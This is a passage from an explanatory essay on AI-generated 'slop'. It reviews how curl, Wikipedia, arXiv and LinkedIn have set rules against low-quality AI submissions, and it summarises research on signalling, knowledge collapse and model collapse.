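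Some people tell him to ignore "the slop", meaning anything made with AI. He refuses, because a vulnerability is just as dangerous to curl's users if a machine found it. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he reserves the word for content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad, so he doesn't apply it to accurate reports that ramble. Silbey and Hartzog's definition might still cover some of them, since a reporter who pastes in hundreds of lines instead of explaining the problem briefly leaves that work to the maintainers, whether or not the lines are true.

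curl's current rules deal with this burden directly. The curl disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their own voice and not to "lazily paste massive, AI-generated explanations". Since 26 October 2026 the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help assess them, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. The project has also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, with or without AI, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. He suspects that some contributors send long AI explanations because they don't understand the changes their software made.

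### Wikipedia

A bad Wikipedia article can mislead readers while editors discuss whether to remove it, and a deletion discussion on the English-language site normally lasts about a week. In August 2025, the site's editors agreed that administrators could delete some suspected AI articles without waiting for a discussion. An article qualifies if it contains evidence that nobody checked it, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user, references to works that don't exist, or citations unrelated to the subject.

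This rule is nominally about whether AI wrote an article, but most of the evidence it requires shows that the submitter failed to check the text. For example, anyone who had read the article even once would have deleted "Here is your Wikipedia article". An AI-written article with real references and subtle mistakes doesn't qualify, so it still has to go through the slower process.

The editors also maintain a long list of signs of AI writing, including inflated claims about a subject's importance, promotional language, vague references to what experts think, and leftover chatbot formatting. They present the list as a guide to what deserves a closer look and warn that people also write this way, which is sensible because models learned these habits from human prose. Anyone can also give a language model the list and ask it to avoid these signs, which would remove them without checking the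 facts.

In March 2026 the English-language site went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use a model for basic copy-editing of their own text, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content, and for translation under separate guidance. Volunteers can now object to an AI-written article without first having to prove that it is bad. The ban also rules out well-sourced articles that an editor drafted with a model and checked line by line, though an editor who does this without disclosing it may never be detected.

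### arXiv

On 31 October 2025, the computer science section of the research server arXiv announced that it would accept review articles and position papers (which argue for a point of view) only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI was involved. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and most were little more than annotated bibliographies. Such papers don't need new experiments, so language models had made them quick to produce.

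arXiv described this as a change of practice rather than policy. It had never officially accepted these types of paper, but its volunteer moderators had let in the ones they thought worthwhile. To judge a review, a moderator has to know the field well enough to see whether the review adds anything. Checking proof that a journal has accepted it is much quicker. The work of judging the paper then falls to the journal's reviewers, who are often volunteers too.

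A good review now reaches readers months later, and a researcher with an urgent policy argument may have to publish it elsewhere. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that the rule also misses most AI-written papers, because they aren't reviews. In January 2026 arXiv added a check on first-time submitters in all fields. An institutional email address is no longer enough by itself, and those who have not already co-authored a paper on arXiv need an established author to endorse them.

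### LinkedIn's button

In July 2026 the detection company Pangram flagged 40% of the long LinkedIn posts it examined and 30% of the short ones as fully AI-generated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). LinkedIn was also blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day. Its users don't need permission to publish, and they post far too much for its staff to read. LinkedIn also contributed to the problem itself, because it used to offer a tool that rewrote people's posts with AI.

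LinkedIn announced that it would recommend generic posts less often instead of removing them. According to TechRadar, it defines slop as low-effort AI-generated content that sounds polished but "lacks any real unique perspective or substance". It planned to look for signs such as em dashes and the phrasing "it's not X, it's Y". The Next Web reports that LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests but gave no figure for false positives, so we can't tell how many good posts it would have demoted.

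On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post and announced that it would replace its rewriting tool with a proofreader. Hari Srinivasan, its chief product officer, said that slop is hard to define and that the reports would help LinkedIn adjust its software. Choosing this option mainly changes what that user sees. Social Media Today reports that it does not flag a breach of the rules and that no single complaint decides how widely a post spreads. LinkedIn also planned to test private notices telling authors when readers found their posts inauthentic, which could help someone who had only meant to tidy up their grammar.

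Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and that views of what LinkedIn classifies as slop fell by 40% compared with a few weeks earlier. The first figure shows that many people are annoyed, though they are less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users. The second is hard to interpret because LinkedIn decides both what counts as slop and how often to show it. If its software wrongly classified a thoughtful post as slop, the views that post lost would count toward the 40% fall.

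The button's name also combines two complaints, so LinkedIn receives the same signal whether a user clicks it because a post seems machine-written or because it is boring. As with the accusations on Hacker News and Reddit, the clicks are probably better evidence of dislike than of authorship. They may be enough for arranging one person's feed, but they are a poor basis for telling authors that they sound like a machine.

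### Whom each rule catches

| What the rule targets | Example | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it misses | What it treats as slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Clarkesworld's ban and Wikipedia's March 2026 ban | People who use AI and check the result carefully | Bad human writers, and people who hide their use of AI | Anything AI wrote |
| Visible signs | LinkedIn's search for stock phrases | People who naturally write that way | Anyone who edits the signs out | Formulaic text |
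| Missing checks | Wikipedia's speedy deletion and arXiv's demand for peer review | Authors of good reviews that no journal has accepted yet | Plausible errors, and AI-written papers of other kinds | Unreviewed text, as in Willison's definition |
| Volume | curl's limit of two open proposals | Productive contributors with many good changes | One bad proposal, or many accounts that send one each | Text that takes up too much of the recipient's time |
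| Readers' complaints | LinkedIn's button | Unpopular authors, and people who merely sound like a chatbot | False or empty posts that readers enjoy | Whatever readers find generic or fake |

A ban on AI authorship suits Clarkesworld better than it would suit curl. The magazine receives thousands of stories a year and can publish only a small fraction, so if it rejects a good AI-assisted story, it can print another one. If curl rejected a report of a real vulnerability because AI had helped write it, an attacker could still find the flaw. Wikipedia is somewhere in between, since a missing article is a loss to readers but a volunteer can write it later.

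Rules against submitting unchecked work most closely address recipients' complaint that they have to do the sender's work. These rules are also the hardest to enforce, because checking leaves few traces. An invented reference shows that nobody looked it up, but even a real reference may not have been read. In practice, Wikipedia catches the most careless contributors, and arXiv accepts delays in exchange for certainty. Limits on volume apply whether or not the sender checked the work. They restrict good and bad contributions alike, but make it harder for one person to take up too much of everyone else's time.

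### Why the best-known cases aren't typical

The Clarkesworld and curl cases are good evidence of how the burden arises. In both, people could submit something in minutes for a possible reward, faced little penalty for being wrong, and left the checking to somebody else. Stenberg's figures for staff time and confirmed vulnerabilities also show how heavy the burden can be for one project.

These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because an editor who receives only a few AI-written stories a year has no reason to close submissions or write a blog post about it. Clarke said the problem was affecting well-known magazines that are always open to submissions much more than those with short submission periods or lower pay. Stenberg's survey of other projects has a similar weakness, because he asked on social media whether others saw the same trend, and people who did were more likely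 to answer.

HackerOne, which hosted curl's bug bounty, had better data because its records included projects that hadn't complained. Over the year before the bounty ended, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted slop, but the other projects paid too, and he couldn't explain why curl was affected so much more.

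## Theories of what cheap text does to knowledge and trust

Clarkesworld could close to submissions for a while, but people who search the web or hire strangers online have to keep reading. Shah (2026), in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, points out that our capacity to read hasn't grown with the supply of text. Researchers have proposed three ways cheap text could do lasting harm. Readers may come to distrust good writing along with bad, public knowledge may shrink to what AI systems repeat most often, and language models may get worse by training on their own output.

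### Good writing that nobody reads

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average gets worse. Sag sees the beginnings of the same problem in AI-written text. People who can't distinguish a thoughtful message from a simulated one will discount both, which makes real effort less rewarding.

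The price of a text is mostly the reader's time. As an illustration, suppose a good text is worth 10 to a reader, a poor one is worth nothing, and reading either costs 2. If a share q of the texts is good and the reader can't tell which, the average gain from reading one is

10q − 2

This is positive only if q is above 0.2, so the reader stops reading once fewer than one text in five is good. With 20 good texts and 60 poor ones, the reader gains 40 by reading everything. If another 40 poor texts arrive, the reader would lose 40 by reading everything, and so gives up on all 120. The 20 good texts haven't changed, but their authors have lost a reader and have less reason to write more.

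A quick way of sorting texts makes a big difference to readers. If a glance subtracts 0.5 from the reader's gain and reliably shows whether a text is worth reading, the average gain is 8q − 0.5, where q is the share of texts that are good. Reading then remains worthwhile as long as at least one text in 16 is good. Language models can therefore hurt readers both by adding poor texts and by making the glance less reliable, since readers can no longer spot writers who know little by their clumsy prose.

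Another economist, Michael Spence, explained in 1973 why such signs work. A signal is informative if it is easier for able people to send than for others, so that mainly able people send it. When a machine lets everyone send the signal without effort, it no longer distinguishes able people from others.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. Proposals copied from the same worker's other applications lost the points for tailoring.

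| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among workers hired | 1.7 percentage points | None |

(The later figures for scores come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.)

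Proposals became more tailored on average but less useful to employers. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to get higher scores. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, those that took longer scored lower. The time spent still predicted a five-star result about as well as before, but employers couldn't see it.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Employers received twice as many applications and may have read each one less carefully. But the link between score and hiring weakened after ChatGPT's release and again after the site introduced its tool, and this timing supports the signalling explanation.

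Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly offset employers' losses from hiring less able workers. Proposals in the real market haven't lost all their information, since a better one was still worth more than half as much as before.

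Hiring hasn't unravelled like Akerlof's car market either, because employers still filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million applications on the same site around the launch of the AI tool. The correlation between tailoring an application and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, but they found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

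### Crowding out novels

Human authors could also lose income simply because readers have more books to choose from. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles and 12% of sales. Over the period, the number of titles with sales each quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so the average title that sold earned less than half as much.

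Part of that fall would probably have happened without AI, because all the books in the first quarter were new releases, while later quarters included more and more old books, which usually sell less. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books over the same period around release, up to 90 days after. By this measure, revenue per book with no AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common.

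This fits the crowding-out theory, but the evidence covers only eight genres, and a rise in human-written books would also leave less money for each author. It is weaker evidence for Akerlof's theory. If readers distrusted all new self-published novels, they should buy fewer of them or stick to authors they already know, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

### What "2.3 times further from the truth" means

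In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) focuses on what AI answers leave out. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

He studies it with a simulation in which everything there is to know about a subject forms a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to search for an idea themselves, get one from an AI system at a lower cost, or do nothing. A person who searches can find an idea anywhere on the curve. The AI system offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which on a normal curve leaves out about 45% of what there is to know.

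Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent finds. People get larger rewards for finds that bring it closer to the truth, so neglected ideas become more valuable. People also gradually learn which source gives larger rewards. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and treats existing public knowledge as the full range of knowledge.

If p is the true curve and q is public knowledge, Peterson measures the distance between them as

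H = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

H is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Price of an AI idea | Distance from the truth after nine generations |
|---|---|
| The same as searching | 0.09 |
| 20% lower | 0.22 |
| 50% lower | 0.40 |

The often-quoted "2.3 times" is the second distance divided by the first, presumably before rounding. It doesn't mean that people hold 2.3 times as many false beliefs. The AI system in the simulation never invents anything, but public knowledge ends up with too much of the centre and too little of the tails. (For the 50% discount, Peterson gives a ratio of 3.2, but his own distances imply about 4.4.)

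The result depends a lot on how much the AI system leaves out. If it covers everything within two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, the tails still thin out, but the loss doesn't keep growing. People who learn faster which source is valuable can partly make up for a larger discount. MINT Research's *AI slop* points out that values such as the 20% discount need evidence. A chatbot's answer can take far less than 80% of the effort of a day in an archive, but it may cover much more than the middle of a subject.

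There is some evidence that models favour typical answers. Peterson had two small models list twenty languages 100 times each. They named Italian, which has about 68 million speakers, 508 times, but mentioned a sign language only once, though about 72 million people use one. The comparison is a little unfair because those 72 million people use many different sign languages.

If Peterson's theory is right, people who rely on AI should draw on a narrower range of sources. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found the opposite among researchers. After researchers began using language models, they became 11.9% more likely to cite books than comparable researchers who hadn't, and they cited slightly newer and less famous work. Citing a book doesn't prove that anyone read it, and the data end in June 2024. Dolezal and others found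 a link between AI text on the web and less variety in meaning, which fits the theory better. Nobody seems to have tracked the range of what the public knows.

### When the advice is good

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion from nearly opposite assumptions. In their model, AI gives people accurate advice about their own situations, so they have less reason to learn for themselves. When people do learn for themselves, they also add to shared knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug might explain it on a public forum, whereas one who gets the fix from an AI system has little to post.

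Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the central idea to an equation:

next year's knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of knowledge lost each year and λ is how much knowledge a unit of effort adds. Total knowledge settles where losses equal additions, at λ × effort / δ. If a tenth is lost each year and learning adds 8 units, knowledge settles at 80. If AI advice halves the effort, knowledge settles at 40. In the full model, less shared knowledge also makes learning less worthwhile, so effort can keep falling until general knowledge disappears.

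This happens only if people cut their effort sharply as the advice improves, and Kallel and El Louadi stress that no one has measured this response. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know. In this model, slop would also do less damage than good advice, because people who get useless answers still have to learn.

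The best evidence for the theory comes from Stack Overflow, a forum for programming questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions posted there fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find out whether solutions still reach people who didn't ask for them.

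### Training on AI text

The theory of model collapse is that language models degenerate if each version trains on the previous version's output. Shumailov and others reported this effect in Nature in 2024. Peterson reproduces an example from their earlier preprint, in which a small model continued a passage about medieval church towers. The original model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation after it listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

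Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in a share p of a model's texts, the chance that a sample of n texts leaves it out completely is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fact appears in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, while a fact that appears in one text in ten is almost certain to be included. A model trained only on a sample that misses a fact can't learn it, and neither can a later model trained only on the first model's output.

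This assumes that AI text replaces the human text. Gerstgrasser and others showed in 2024 that adding AI text to the original human data avoids collapse (cited in *AI slop*). The text with the rare fact then stays in the training data, however much AI text is added.

Later researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work on both sides, including an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse and that each training round may need fresh human text. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-generated data can stop a model from improving. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model if AI data replaces all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% of real data changes the result.

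Some of this disagreement is about the definition of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition and still write useful prose, unlike the model whose output degenerated into a list of jackrabbits.

Developers can also check AI text before training on it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that selects AI-written questions, gets verified answers to them and adds both to all the earlier verified data. Each round then starts from the same base model, so errors in one trained model don't pass directly to the next.

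New models have kept improving as AI text spreads across the web, which is evidence against uncontrolled collapse. But developers filter their training data and rarely publish how much of it AI wrote, so this improvement doesn't show that unfiltered web text is harmless.

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up AI text without further training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this and finds that a model's answers collapse when it retrieves pages based on its own earlier answers. People can contribute to this feedback loop by asking ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writing their own articles from the list. An AI-text detector would correctly label those articles human-written, even though the model chose the films.

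### How readers adapt

These theories are most pessimistic if people don't change their behavior, but there is evidence that people do. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference. In 2018, papers whose abstracts used general vocabulary that was one standard deviation more elaborate tended to score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the difference was −0.015 standard deviations, so reviewers no longer gave such papers higher scores.

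To check whether the papers or the reviewers had changed, Zheng used AI reviews of papers from all those years. One family of models had generated the reviews in early 2025 with the same prompt. The AI reviewer's preference for elaborate vocabulary hardly changed, going from 0.080 to 0.082. Zheng concludes that human reviewers learned to discount a cue that had become easy to produce.

Reviewers may instead have been judging the research all along. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. If elaborate prose now often accompanies weak research, reviewers who ignore style would also stop giving elaborately written papers higher scores, while an AI reviewer swayed by style would keep doing so. Under either explanation, fancy vocabulary no longer seems to help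 authors with human reviewers.

Employers on Freelancer.com also began to rely more on reputation as tailored proposals became less informative. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. This protects employers but is hard on beginners, who have no reputation to show. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never won a job on the site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards.

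However, good prose was never an entirely fair signal of good research. A researcher writing in a second language could do excellent work and still describe it awkwardly. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting language models was associated with 43% to 89% more papers from authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% more from authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers may be weak, but readers who can no longer judge by fluency will also overlook fewer good papers because of awkward English.

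Copied answers can do less damage if people notice when they fail. Rogers' paradox, from the study of cultural evolution, is that copying others can spread through a population without making it better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others in which people can also copy an AI system. In these simulations, the paradox disappears if people relearn something for themselves after a copied answer fails. Someone who follows bad advice to pour hot water on a waxy carpet soon finds out that it was bad, but a patient who never hears of a rare explanation for their symptoms may not realise that anything is missing.

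Cheap text can also reach people nobody used to write for, which extends Kommers and colleagues' argument about unmet demand to text. Suppose a guide to a rare illness costs $500 to write in Icelandic and would be worth $10 to each of 30 families, or $300 in total. Nobody will write it for profit. If a nurse can check an AI translation for $60, the guide is worth producing even for so few readers.

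If this theory is right, there should be more useful material in small languages and on obscure subjects. To test it, researchers would have to ask the intended readers whether the text helped them and what they would have read without it. The book market offers only indirect evidence. Novels written substantially by AI do sell, but none of the books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether AI had written any of the text, so some buyers may not have known that it had. Reimers and Waldfogel, whose work Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found that books flagged as AI-written got lower ratings than human-written ones.
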